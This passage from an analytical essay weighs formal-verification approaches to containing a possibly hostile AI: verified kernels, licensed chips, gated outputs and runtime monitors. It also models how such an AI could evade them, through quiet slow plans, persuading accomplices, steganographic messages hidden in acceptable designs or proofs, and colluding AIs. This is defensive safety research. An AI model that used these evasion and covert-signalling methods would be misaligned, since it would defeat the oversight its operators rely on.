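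But a capable AI might be slow because it is careful. If its 100-day plan is quiet enough to cut the daily chance of detection to 0.1 per cent, it has about a 90 per cent chance of going unnoticed, and closing the other channels has not reduced the risk. Delay helps only if overseers can see what the AI is doing while they can still switch it off.

### Whether a catastrophe needs one thing to go wrong or several

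People who write about AI catastrophe disagree about whether it would require several conditions to hold together or any one of several. The reference page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Joseph Carlsmith, whose 2021 report on power-seeking AI takes the first view, with Nate Soares, who takes the second. It also notes that both views are simplifications, because a disaster might happen if conditions 1 and 2 are both true, or if condition 3 is true on its own.

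Barrett and Baum's model has this mixed form. It is a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out how a system such as a nuclear plant could fail, and it covers catastrophes caused by an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent. Six conditions must all hold:

- Superintelligence is possible by this route.
- Somebody builds the initial AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
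- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nobody deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

Preventing any one of these conditions would prevent the catastrophe, but a component guarantee would usually only make a condition less likely, because the conditions are broad and some can be met in many ways. Containment, for example, could fail through any of the escapes or voluntary releases Sotala describes, and a component guarantee would usually block only one of them. The four conditions about containment, goals and deterrence are also unlikely to be independent, since an AI clever enough to defeat containment is probably better at hiding bad goals too.

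An argument by Jackson and colleagues supports premise 4, that nobody can list all the channels. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can usually specify in advance how their systems might fail. Jackson and colleagues think this isn't true of general-purpose AI in open-ended settings, where new kinds of failure emerge that are hard to list. Even for safes and email, Schneier suggests passing the attack tree to someone else and repeating the process, perhaps for months, and he admits there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack.

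Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and others that works around this. Its users go through an AI's capabilities, its knowledge, the things it can act on and the parts of the world it could affect, and ask where each could be a bottleneck. This lets them look for shared steps without first listing every scenario or plan. They can't prove that every plan uses the bottleneck, because that would require a complete list, which nobody can have according to premise 4.

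Closing some channels can lower the risk even when others stay open. In the example with the shared first step, cutting that step reduced a hostile AI's best chance from 10 per cent to 1. Suppose the analysts missed a sixth plan, which avoids the shared step and works 2 per cent of the time. The AI's best chance is then 2 per cent. Nobody can certify the system as safe, and the analysts are wrong about how safe it is, but they have still removed four-fifths of the risk. If the missed plan works 9 per cent of the time, they have removed only a tenth of it. Premise 4 therefore undermines confidence in component guarantees more than their effect, unless the missed plans are about as likely to work as the ones on the list.

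### How open particular channels are

The sums show what would have to be true for the substitution argument to succeed, and some of it can be measured, at least for current systems. For software, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had reached real outside systems without authorisation during testing. Researchers have studied persuasion and biology in controlled experiments.

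The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four preregistered experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first experiment, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the policy again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

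The strongest human team was a group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation, and the AI beat them by another 4.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The debaters who came back still trailed the AI by 4.1 points after about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

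In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

This is strong evidence for premise 1 in the case of persuasion, but weaker evidence that persuasion is a good substitute for other channels. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations after about four and a half months. The participants had also volunteered for a survey and had little at stake, which is very different from persuading a guard to open a laboratory.

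But these are averages, and a hostile AI might need only one accomplice. If it could approach a thousand people, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing to help, it would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one helper. Any of the others might report it, so detection matters a great deal here too.

In the same study, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Setting these limits required no proof and no model of human psychology. The limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater, so the limits only partly closed the channel.

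Biology looks more like a sequence of steps. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Most of the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so they were more than a year old by October 2026.

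The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models seem to have helped with growing cells, where 69 per cent of people with them succeeded and 55 per cent of those without, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were much less useful for assembling DNA, because they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

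This is to be expected from a chain of required steps. In the three-step attack, raising the chance of success at one step by a quarter, from 50 per cent to 62.5, raises the overall chance only from 12.5 per cent to about 15.6. Help with a step that most people manage anyway achieves little while a harder step remains. The same contrast appears in tests without laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems at a computer and found that access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17.

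The trial does not rule out a substantial effect, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with access to the models also got further through the procedures at almost every stage. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

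Participants in the trial didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. A real attack would require this extra work, which gives defenders more places to stop it. But the step that held participants back in 2025 may become easier, so a defence that relies on that one step has to keep it difficult as AI improves. Hong and colleagues mention newer AI tools, trained specifically for biology, that make far fewer mistakes in analysing sequences.

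## What verified components can do against catastrophe

Blocking a step does the most good when many plans depend on it. In 2011, for example, the security researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed four ways to replace all the software in a car without touching it. They could infect a repair shop's diagnostic computer, exploit a bug in the car's Bluetooth interface, phone the car until they broke its authentication (which took 128 calls on average), or get someone to play a CD with an attack hidden in a song. Fixing any one of these would have left the other three. But all four gave an attacker control of the brakes because every computer in the car could communicate with every other.

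Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe these attacks as background to a US military research programme they managed. The programme's engineers used proofs to stop an intruder in one part of a vehicle from reaching the rest.

### Attacks on a helicopter

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the programme, called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Its aircraft team worked first on a small quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself but has room for two pilots. The researchers assumed that attackers knew the full design and source code but had no physical access to the vehicles. They also assumed that the hardware was correct.

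Professional penetration testers, known as the red team, first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They could take over the quadcopter mid-flight by telling it to ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer and sending their own commands. They could also have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by some of the researchers involved.

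The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved that the new software had no memory errors such as buffer overflows, which attackers often use to run their own code. They also proved that it discarded every message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that it would eventually pass every valid message to the motor controller. The red team had six more weeks and the new source code, but couldn't break in.

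In the next, harder test, the researchers put an unverified camera application on board, running on Linux, and gave the red team full control of that part of the system. After another six weeks, the red team had not got out of the camera's partition or disturbed the flight of either vehicle. When they attacked the quadcopter from inside in flight, they destroyed the camera application but affected nothing the aircraft needed to fly. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The researchers say its safety pilot never touched the controls, while DARPA describes a flight under attack with two test pilots at the controls.

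The partition held because of seL4, a kernel that researchers at Data61 in Australia had proved correct. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. The main theorem is that seL4's 10,000 or so lines of C can do only what its specification allows. Other theorems are about the programs that run on it. Given a policy that lists what each program may access, the researchers proved that no program can ever gain more access than the policy grants. They also proved a property called integrity, which has roughly this form:

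For every program p, and all data d that the policy does not let p change: running p leaves d unchanged.

The best argument for narrow proofs is that the theorem covers every program that anyone could put in the camera's partition, including one written by a superintelligence. If the theorem's assumptions hold, extra intelligence doesn't help an attacker change protected data. The red team's failure shows only that certain people could not break out in six weeks, and a superintelligence would be a much better attacker. Its attacks are useful mainly as a test of the theorem's assumptions.

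This assurance is expensive. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took about two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct, and that the team spent nine more improving their tools. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for every line of code. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* described the aircraft work as a four-and-a-half-year, $18 million project.

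The theorems also leave a lot out. The proof that programs cannot read one another's secrets does not cover timing channels, in which one program learns about another by measuring how long operations take. The researchers excluded radio jamming and assumed that the cryptography was strong. They had theorems about the kernel and its configuration, but only an informal argument that the whole aircraft was secure. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS also didn't consider commands that look harmless but make an aircraft fail.

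A maximalist would point out that the quadcopter provably acts on every valid message it receives, so an AI that steals the operator's credentials, or talks the operator into sending its commands, gains reliable control of the aircraft. This is a good objection to treating secure software as sufficient, but another component can limit the damage. In the programme's last phase, engineers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other behaviour to keep the aircraft inside a set area. In the final demonstration, malware loaded by a maintenance worker and malware already installed on a camera both failed to take the helicopter out of its zone. A geofence should also restrict an AI that has the operator's credentials, as long as they don't let it move the fence, though the AI could still do harm inside it.

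### Software that many systems share

Verified software could reduce the risk of catastrophe much more by protecting code that many systems share than by securing one helicopter, which hardly changes the risk. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a missing check in a widely used cryptographic library that let attackers copy secret keys from any computer running the library without leaving a trace. Remote attacks can hit many systems in different places at once, and a physical attack on that scale takes far more resources. Verifying a shared library or kernel could therefore remove the same weakness from a very large number of computers.

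Nora Ammann, who now leads ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* for using such proofs to secure power grids, water supplies, transport and supply chains. This would make it harder for rogue people and AIs to cause large-scale havoc, and society would keep more of its ability to manage the arrival of advanced AI.

Ammann also prefers proofs to AI tools that look for bugs, because those tools don't clearly favour defenders. Attackers can use the same tools to find bugs to exploit. If a program has no exploitable bugs, there is nothing for an attacker's tool to find. She thinks verified software could plausibly let defenders leave the "cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely".

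HACMS only partly supports this. Ammann writes that it showed that eliminating all exploitable bugs is feasible, but Fisher and colleagues confine themselves to errors in how programmers implement a system. Security also depends on passwords, configuration, hardware and whether users misuse the system. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever verify all software as thoroughly as seL4, and they recommended verifying the software that helps protect everything else, such as kernels, compilers and cryptography.

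Tests of compilers show how well verification can work and where it stops working. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original C program. John Regehr, a programming-languages researcher, tested it and other compilers with randomised programs and found 325 bugs across them. CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware. In the verified middle of the compiler, about six CPU-years of testing found none of the errors that had turned up in every other compiler. An intelligent attacker would presumably target the unverified parts and the assumptions.

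Defenders need to describe much less of the world than the builders of a gate would. To prove that a power station's control software ignores unauthenticated commands, an engineer has to describe only that software and the machine it runs on. Proving that an AI's new program will never exploit a flaw in somebody else's database would require describing every database the program might reach, including flaws nobody has discovered.

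Even Dalrymple now emphasises this kind of defence. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he said that the openings for a rogue AI were then mostly in software. He thinks cyber attack is the only kind of attack that people can fundamentally defend against.

A maximalist can accept all this and reply that the AI will use persuasion instead. If it persuades a power station's operators to shut the station down, secure software will carry out their instructions. This objection is weaker the more the AI's skill at hacking exceeds its skill at persuasion. Secure infrastructure can also help against attacks through other channels, because people need electricity and communications to notice and respond to them.

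### Chips that enforce limits

Every AI needs computing hardware, so hardware is the component that comes closest to being involved in every possible AI catastrophe. Omohundro argues that once hardware has provable protections, people could put hard limits on AIs' computing power and ability to replicate.

One way to do this would be to build chips that run only licensed programs. Engineers would then have to prove at least four things:

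- The chip runs nothing without a valid licence, whether a program arrives in the normal way, in a firmware update or through a port meant for testing.
- The chip counts its operations correctly and stops when the licence runs out.
- A licence for one chip does not work on another, so that an AI can't start running elsewhere just by copying its files.
- The chip rejects forged licences, assuming that the cryptography is sound and the issuer keeps its key secret.

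All four are component guarantees, but limiting each chip separately would not be enough. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 1,000 units of computing and each licence allows one unit a month. A thousand chips could finish the run in a month without any chip exceeding its limit. The issuer would therefore have to track licences across many chips, and an AI could attack the issuer instead of the chips.

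The theorem is also about a design, and the physical machine that runs the AI may not match it. One critic whom Ammann quotes asks how anyone can know that the machine has no secret backdoors or manufacturing defects. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but Ammann accepts that users must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. HACMS is little help here because it assumed correct hardware and attackers without physical access, whereas a chip that enforces limits has to work even when its owner wants to defeat it and can take it apart.

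The difficulty also depends on what the chip enforces. A limit on the number of operations is simple to state. If the chip must check that a program is harmless, somebody has to specify how the program could affect the world, and that specification is the kind of world model required under the maximalist argument.

Even perfect licensed chips would not constrain an AI that runs on other chips, such as those already sold or those from factories outside the scheme. If 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power stayed outside, an AI confined to those chips could carry out a plan that needs 2 per cent but not one that needs 10 per cent. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that a plan needs, so the scheme could become less effective over time. Licensed chips also wouldn't stop an AI from persuading people while staying within its limits.

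When a critic suggested that an AGI could build its own infrastructure underground or off the planet, Omohundro agreed that hidden AIs were potentially a huge problem. The end states he envisions require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before that would be the most dangerous. He suggests networks of sensors that provably transmit nothing unless they detect a specified situation. These might let rival powers monitor one another without revealing their secrets. He says he doesn't yet understand the dynamics very well.

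The maximalist is therefore right that chips cannot be the only defence. But incomplete coverage is as serious a problem for a gate. Tegmark and Omohundro's version of the plan also relies on provable chips to make powerful AIs comply, so its world-model guarantee depends on a component guarantee. Even without a gate, chips would lower the risk from plans that need more computing power than an AI could get from other hardware.

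### A factory that makes only masks

Dalrymple thinks biology is harder to defend than software, though not impossible. People can't breathe in a pathogen if no particles reach them from where it is being developed. Protective equipment and buildings with positive air pressure could help keep particles out, but they are expensive to make in large quantities. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a superintelligence might run a factory that makes more factories, which would produce protective equipment all over the world. Engineers would verify that the robots make only masks, and therefore not drones, instead of having to verify that a particular genetic code isn't a virus.

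The required theorem might have this form:

For every instruction the managing AI can send: every object that leaves the factory is a mask of the approved design.

To prove this, engineers would need a model of the robots, the materials and the control software, but not of the human body or the economy. The theorem would cover more of the physical world than the theorems about seL4, but far less than a guarantee about everything a general AI might do. If the factories could build other factories, engineers would also have to prove that the first factory builds only approved factories, and that each approved factory builds only masks or more approved factories.

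Such a proof would still be difficult. A robot that can make a mask can probably make other things, so the managing AI must be unable to rewrite the robot's control software, and a verified kernel could help ensure this. The definition of a mask must exclude masks with contaminated filters. The factory must be unable to release anything dangerous in its waste, and the theorem must cover all of the AI's outputs, including any emails to suppliers.

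Masks work regardless of who released a pathogen or whether anyone predicted the attack. A maximalist could rightly object that they help only after a release and do nothing about software or persuasion. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and protective equipment prevents 70 per cent of those infections, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out. The masks reduce the risk, and the proof makes it safer to use a powerful AI to produce them quickly. Dalrymple sees this as a way to make society more resilient to rogue AI, which he no longer expects people to prevent.

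### Turning a network's knowledge into verified code

Tegmark proposes in *Provably Safe AI* that people use their most powerful neural networks to discover new knowledge and algorithms, but not deploy the networks themselves. AI would then turn the discoveries into ordinary software with a proof of correctness. Tegmark says that if Yoshua Bengio worked out a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write code they could verify, rather than put him on board to steer.

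In what Tegmark calls vericoding, a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the code and the proof. He reports results for this and for an easier task, in which the code already exists:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Prove that existing code meets its specification | 96%, up from 68% a year earlier |
| Write code and a proof from a specification, in Dafny | 82% |
| The same, in Rust | 44% |
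| The same, in Lean | 27% |

None of the four figures measures how well knowledge can be extracted from neural networks, although the summary published with the talk links the 96 per cent to the proposal for doing so. The figures suggest that AI could greatly reduce the labour of proof, which took 11 person-years for seL4, but success on test problems doesn't show that an AI could verify a whole kernel. Tegmark expected all the figures to improve soon, and said that his group and its partners were working on verifying the messaging app Signal.

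Tegmark's case for extraction is a conjecture. Cats can't write code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into code. He infers that the fraction grows with intelligence, so a network close to superintelligence should be very good at explaining itself in code. Two examples are weak evidence of a trend, and the knowledge that can't be turned into code might include some of the most useful. People can write down how to sort a list much more easily than how to recognise a friend's face. The work that Dalrymple describes to The Cognitive Revolution allows a compromise, in which verified software may contain small neural networks that each do only one thing, so that people can check them.

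Extraction already gives the maximalist part of what they want, because people check an AI's output before using it. But the check shows only that the code meets its specification, which may leave out the code's effects on the world. For a rocket, well-understood physics supplies much of what is missing. For an AI that advises a government, nobody knows how to write the specification, and people may run the neural network instead. The maximalist is right that extraction would not make this use safe, but a gate would also need a specification. Where people can write one, extraction could close some channels completely. For example, a verified program that plans delivery routes can't persuade anyone, as long as the network that wrote it has no other way to communicate.

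### Self-driving cars and social engineering

Software can be worth verifying even if people remain easy to fool, according to a reply in the discussion of *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*. The post describes how engineers might build a provably safe car. They would start with a verified kernel, use sensors with known failure rates, and add formal rules for responsible driving, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A neural network could still drive the car, but simpler verified code would block any action that broke the rules.

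Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objected that nobody can prove safety in an open world. A self-driving car would need to recognise when it faced something outside its designers' experience, and he believes nobody can guarantee that it would. The car would also have to predict the movements of toddlers, kangaroos and people riding new kinds of scooter.

The post's author agreed about the open world but defended the narrower goal by comparing it to writing secure code. Programmers can write code that resists every known technical exploit, even though it will not stop social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person into giving them access. The author replied that insisting on a solution to social engineering first means "sabotaging progress in a tractable area". Dietterich suggested calling the approach "provable safety modulo assumptions", and the author changed the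 title.

A more important correction concerned the post's claim that cars following the rules would *have* accidents only if their sensors were wrong. After a commenter pointed out that the road might be slippery or that pedestrians might not follow the rules, the author changed "have" to "cause". The corrected claim covers only accidents the car is responsible for, so a car can meet the standard and still be in a crash that someone else causes. This standard is reasonable for a driver but too weak by itself for catastrophic risk, because people need to know how likely the catastrophe is, whoever is responsible.

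The comparison with social engineering shows that secure code is worth having, but not that it greatly reduces catastrophic risk, since a maximalist can again reply that the AI would switch to persuasion. The post also concedes that a strongly superhuman AI might find "devious edge cases" or exploit new physics. But forcing the AI to deal with people would give defenders more chances to catch it, because anyone it tries to trick might report the attempt, while an attack like Heartbleed leaves no trace.

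## How gating an AI's outputs is meant to cover every channel

Advocates hope that a gate that checks every output will stop an AI from switching channels. Omohundro explains in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the AI may run any computation but must submit a proof with every solution. The gate covers every channel only if premise 5 is true and all of the AI's effects begin as outputs.

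### One request, from start to finish

Dalrymple explained to The Cognitive Revolution how people could get useful work out of a superintelligent AI that nobody trusts. In the example, a health service wants a better protective mask, and such an AI is the best designer available. People would give the AI a problem written in the language of the world model. They would not talk to it, because it might persuade them to let it out.

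The problem might require a mask that costs at most 50 pence, weighs at most 10 grams and stops at least 99 per cent of fine particles. (Dalrymple mentions cost, weight and efficiency, but these figures are invented.) Every term needs a definition in the model. "Stops", for example, has to refer to equations for how air carries particles through fibres and round the edges of a mask. The people who write the problem then add a ranked list of perhaps 50 more criteria that they don't really care about, such as the smoothest surface and the most uniform curvature. These break ties, so the AI can't choose between designs that would otherwise be equally good.

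The AI works inside a sealed computer and returns a design, along with a proof that the design is the best one if the world model is right. A small program then checks the proof. In his ARIA thesis, Dalrymple wants this checker to be formally verified too. If the proof is wrong, the AI gets an error message or a counterexample and can try again. If the proof is right, the design leaves the computer and a factory can start making masks.

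The proof should go only to the checker. The same theorem can have many valid proofs, so the AI could pick one that contains a message for whoever reads it. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a 2010 blog post that anticipates much of this scheme, warns that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis might also encode a threat that tricks its readers into giving the AI more influence.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that a gate cannot always decide whether a program is safe if the AI submits it without a proof, though that arrangement would be simpler. The paper calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. No algorithm can be both for any non-trivial class of dangerous programs defined by their behaviour. A finite blacklist can't even be sound, because the class contains infinitely many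 programs.

A gate that requires proof of safety blocks every program without one, including many harmless ones. The AI has to find the proofs, and nobody has to list the dangerous programs, which is an advantage if premise 4 is right that nobody could. A list of permitted outputs also works if people have checked everything on it. Omohundro suggests this for DNA synthesisers, which would make only sequences that a biosafety board had approved.

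### Proofs instead of forecasts

Dalrymple says a world model need not simulate the whole planet to cover everything a mask or a molecule might do, though people commonly think it must. Nobody can forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but a model might still support a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent. The proof only requires knowing something about all the possible futures, not which one will happen.

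Physical laws can sometimes provide such a bound without anyone listing the ways harm could happen. Suppose a device sits in a litre of water and its only energy source is a battery holding 10 kilojoules. Heating a litre of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the device cannot raise the water's average temperature by more than about 2.4 degrees, whatever software it runs. Dalrymple mentions port-Hamiltonian reasoning, which applies this kind of argument to larger systems by tracking the energy each part stores and exchanges with its neighbours.

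This is probably the best answer to the tension between premises 4 and 5, although nobody has found a quantity like energy that limits how far a message can change someone's mind.

Biology may fall between heat and persuasion in how hard it is to model. One critic claimed that predicting how virulent a virus is would require simulating an entire body at the molecular level. Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that this is unnecessary if the aim is to show that a virus can't infect anyone. It would be enough to show that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. Each calculation would cover only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres.

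Ammann accepts that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, since they have to enter cells too. A bigger problem for the maximalist argument is that the test covers only one kind of harm. A sequence that passes could still produce a toxin or infect crops, and ruling out each of these harms would need its own specification and proof.

A proof may also use neural networks, provided that it shows how wrong they can be. Suppose that T is how much hotter an object is than its surroundings, and that it cools according to the equation dT/dt = −T, with time in hours. A neural network proposes a curve for T. The proof shows that the curve starts at the right temperature and never violates the equation by more than 0.1 degrees per hour. The network's error e then obeys:

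de/dt = −e + r, where r is always between −0.1 and 0.1.

The error starts at zero and can never exceed 0.1 degrees, because at that size the −e term pushes it back at least as fast as r can push it up. Proving this doesn't require knowing how the network works, but it does depend on cooling making errors shrink. In a chaotic system small errors grow, and the same method soon gives a bound too loose to be useful.

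Dalrymple expects a superintelligence's designs and proofs to be too complicated for people to understand. He thinks the assumptions behind the proofs could still be scientific statements that people can audit, although the work might take hundreds of thousands of scientists with help from AI. These audited assumptions form the world model, and the guarantee is only as good as that model. In mid-2026 the work on such models was still almost entirely theoretical, and he expected the first useful tools at the end of 2027.

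### Joining proofs about parts

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, told Dalrymple that he struggles to see how narrow proofs could add up to large-scale safety. Part of the answer is assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers specify what each part of a system will do as long as its surroundings behave in a certain way. They prove each of these contracts separately, then prove that the parts meet one another's assumptions.

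For example, suppose that a room contains a bank of batteries and a cooler. The batteries give off more heat if the room gets too hot, and the cooler can't cope if the batteries give off too much heat. Engineers prove two contracts:

- If the batteries give off at most 5 kilowatts of heat in one minute, the cooler keeps the room below 30°C in the next, except with a probability of at most 1 in a billion.
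- If the room is below 30°C in one minute, the batteries give off at most 5 kilowatts in the next, except with a probability of at most 2 in a billion.

Neither contract alone shows that the room stays cool. But if the room is below 30°C and the batteries are within their limit in the first minute, the chance that either condition fails in the second minute is at most 3 in a billion. The same argument applies to the third minute, and so on. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance that either condition fails during a year is at most 525,600 × 3 in a billion, or about 0.16 per cent. Adding the probabilities is valid even if the failures are not independent.

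The one-minute delay is essential. Without it, each contract would require a part to meet its guarantee only if the other part was meeting its own at the same moment. A room at 60°C with batteries giving off 20 kilowatts would then break neither contract, because both assumptions would be false.

A world-model guarantee can therefore consist largely of component guarantees, as long as each part's assumptions are either proven by another part's contract or stated explicitly in the world model. The two kinds of guarantee are thus less distinct than the maximalist suggests, and work on components could later become part of a larger proof.

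The method can fail if the parts affect one another in ways that no contract mentions. If acid leaking from the batteries corrodes the cooler, the proof about the cooler no longer applies. Premise 4 is therefore a problem inside the world model as well, since somebody has to think of the acid or find a bound that covers it. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that some AI components have no formal specification. For instance, nobody can fully define correct object detection for a self-driving car. They cite techniques that start from a requirement on the whole car and automatically work out contracts for its parts.

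### Handing control to a backup

An AI that balances a power grid has to issue new commands all the time, whereas a finished mask makes no decisions. It would be very hard to prove in advance that every command the AI might give is safe.

Engineers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s using the Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes. An advanced controller, which may be too complicated to verify, normally runs the system. When a monitor detects that the system is too close to danger, a switch hands control to a simpler backup controller. In one aircraft system for avoiding collisions with the ground, the backup simply rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

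Suppose an AI drives a trolley towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and the brakes need 10 metres to stop it. The monitor checks the trolley every tenth of a second, during which it travels one metre. The trolley is recoverable as long as it is at least 10 metres from the wall.

At 12 metres, two more steps would leave the trolley 10 metres away, so the AI can stay in control. At 11 metres, they would leave it 9 metres away, which is too close. The monitor therefore lets the AI take one more step and then applies the brakes at 10 metres, stopping the trolley just before the wall.

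The monitor checks at most two-tenths of a second ahead, but that is enough to keep the trolley from ever hitting the wall. If the trolley is recoverable now, and the monitor allows only steps that keep it recoverable, it will always be recoverable, even if the AI tries to crash it. Engineers need to prove facts about the brakes, the monitor and the trolley's speed, but not about the AI's intentions.

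People disagree about how much engineers must prove about the backup. Some want to focus most of the verification on the backup, the monitor and the switch, while others don't assume that the backup is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, checking the backup's commands while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes give unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions. Ammann cites this design as a reason to think that guarantees over short periods could still be useful.

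Backups can also work with contracts. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a system whose components can run uncertified advanced controllers, while the architecture ensures that the components still meet the contracts that the proof about the whole system relies on.

Gating is a strong answer to the worry that nobody can prove anything about an advanced AI's long-term behaviour, but it works only where there is a safe state to return to. A trolley can stop and a power grid can switch to more cautious operation, but nobody can recall a released pathogen or make people forget a message they have read. For irreversible outputs like these, which include two of the channels that worry maximalists most, the proof has to cover all the later effects before the gate opens.

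### What an AI can say by choosing an answer

Even an output that meets the specification can be a channel. If k designs would all pass the gate, the AI's choice among them can carry up to log₂ k bits of information. With 1,024 acceptable designs, for example, the AI can send up to 10 bits.

Real designs could leave much more room for hidden messages. Suppose a file describes a mask's surface using 10,000 points, and the AI can place each point slightly higher or slightly lower without making the mask any worse. There are then 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ acceptable masks, and the AI can send 10,000 bits by choosing among them. That is enough for 1,250 characters of ordinary text, which could contain instructions for another AI that reads the file. Hiding a message inside something that looks harmless is called steganography.

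The unique-answer requirement is a response to this. The AI must prove that its design is acceptable and also that every other acceptable design ranks lower. It can then only give the answer or refuse, so it can send at most one bit. (Refusal is always an extra option, so the exact limit is log₂(k + 1), which is 1 when k is 1 and very slightly more than 10 when k is 1,024.)

This is why Dalrymple wants so many tie-breakers. If each one only halved the number of designs, 50 of them could reduce about a million billion designs to one. Fifty halvings would be far too few for the mask with 10,000 adjustable points, but a criterion such as "the smoothest surface" restricts all the points at once. If the number of possible files is finite, a final rule that picks the first file in alphabetical order would also guarantee a unique answer.

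Proving that an answer is unique is much harder than asking for a unique answer. Anyone can check that a delivery route is shorter than 500 kilometres by adding up the distances. To prove that it is the shortest possible route, the AI has to rule out all the others, and 20 stops can come in more than two billion billion orders. A clever proof can rule out huge numbers of routes at once, but many problems may have no proof of manageable length. Ammann suggests relaxing the requirement if necessary, by limiting how much information the choice of answer can carry instead of insisting on a single answer.

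*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* proposed a different way to get an answer that the AI has not chosen. People would ask a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a proof of a certain length that begins with a 1. The AI could say yes only by giving a valid proof to a filter, which would pass on the yes but not the proof. Together, the answers would spell out the shortest proof, or the first in order if several were equally short. A more efficient version would add random constraints until only one proof satisfied them all, and could find a proof a trillion symbols long with about 80 questions.

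An AI could falsely say no. To prevent this, the post proposed using a new AI for each question and threatening to destroy any that failed to find a proof. Readers objected that the AIs might cooperate by predicting one another's choices, even without any contact. The author later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". A proof of uniqueness avoids this particular weakness, because an AI that must prove no better answer exists can't steer people towards a worse one by lying about the better one.

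Even if the AI can send only one bit per request, 1,000 requests give it up to 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. The AI could also exploit how people react when it refuses. Suppose engineers submit 1,000 different specifications for a mask and build the only one that the AI answers. Although each answer is unique, the AI has chosen one mask out of 1,000, which conveys about 10 bits.

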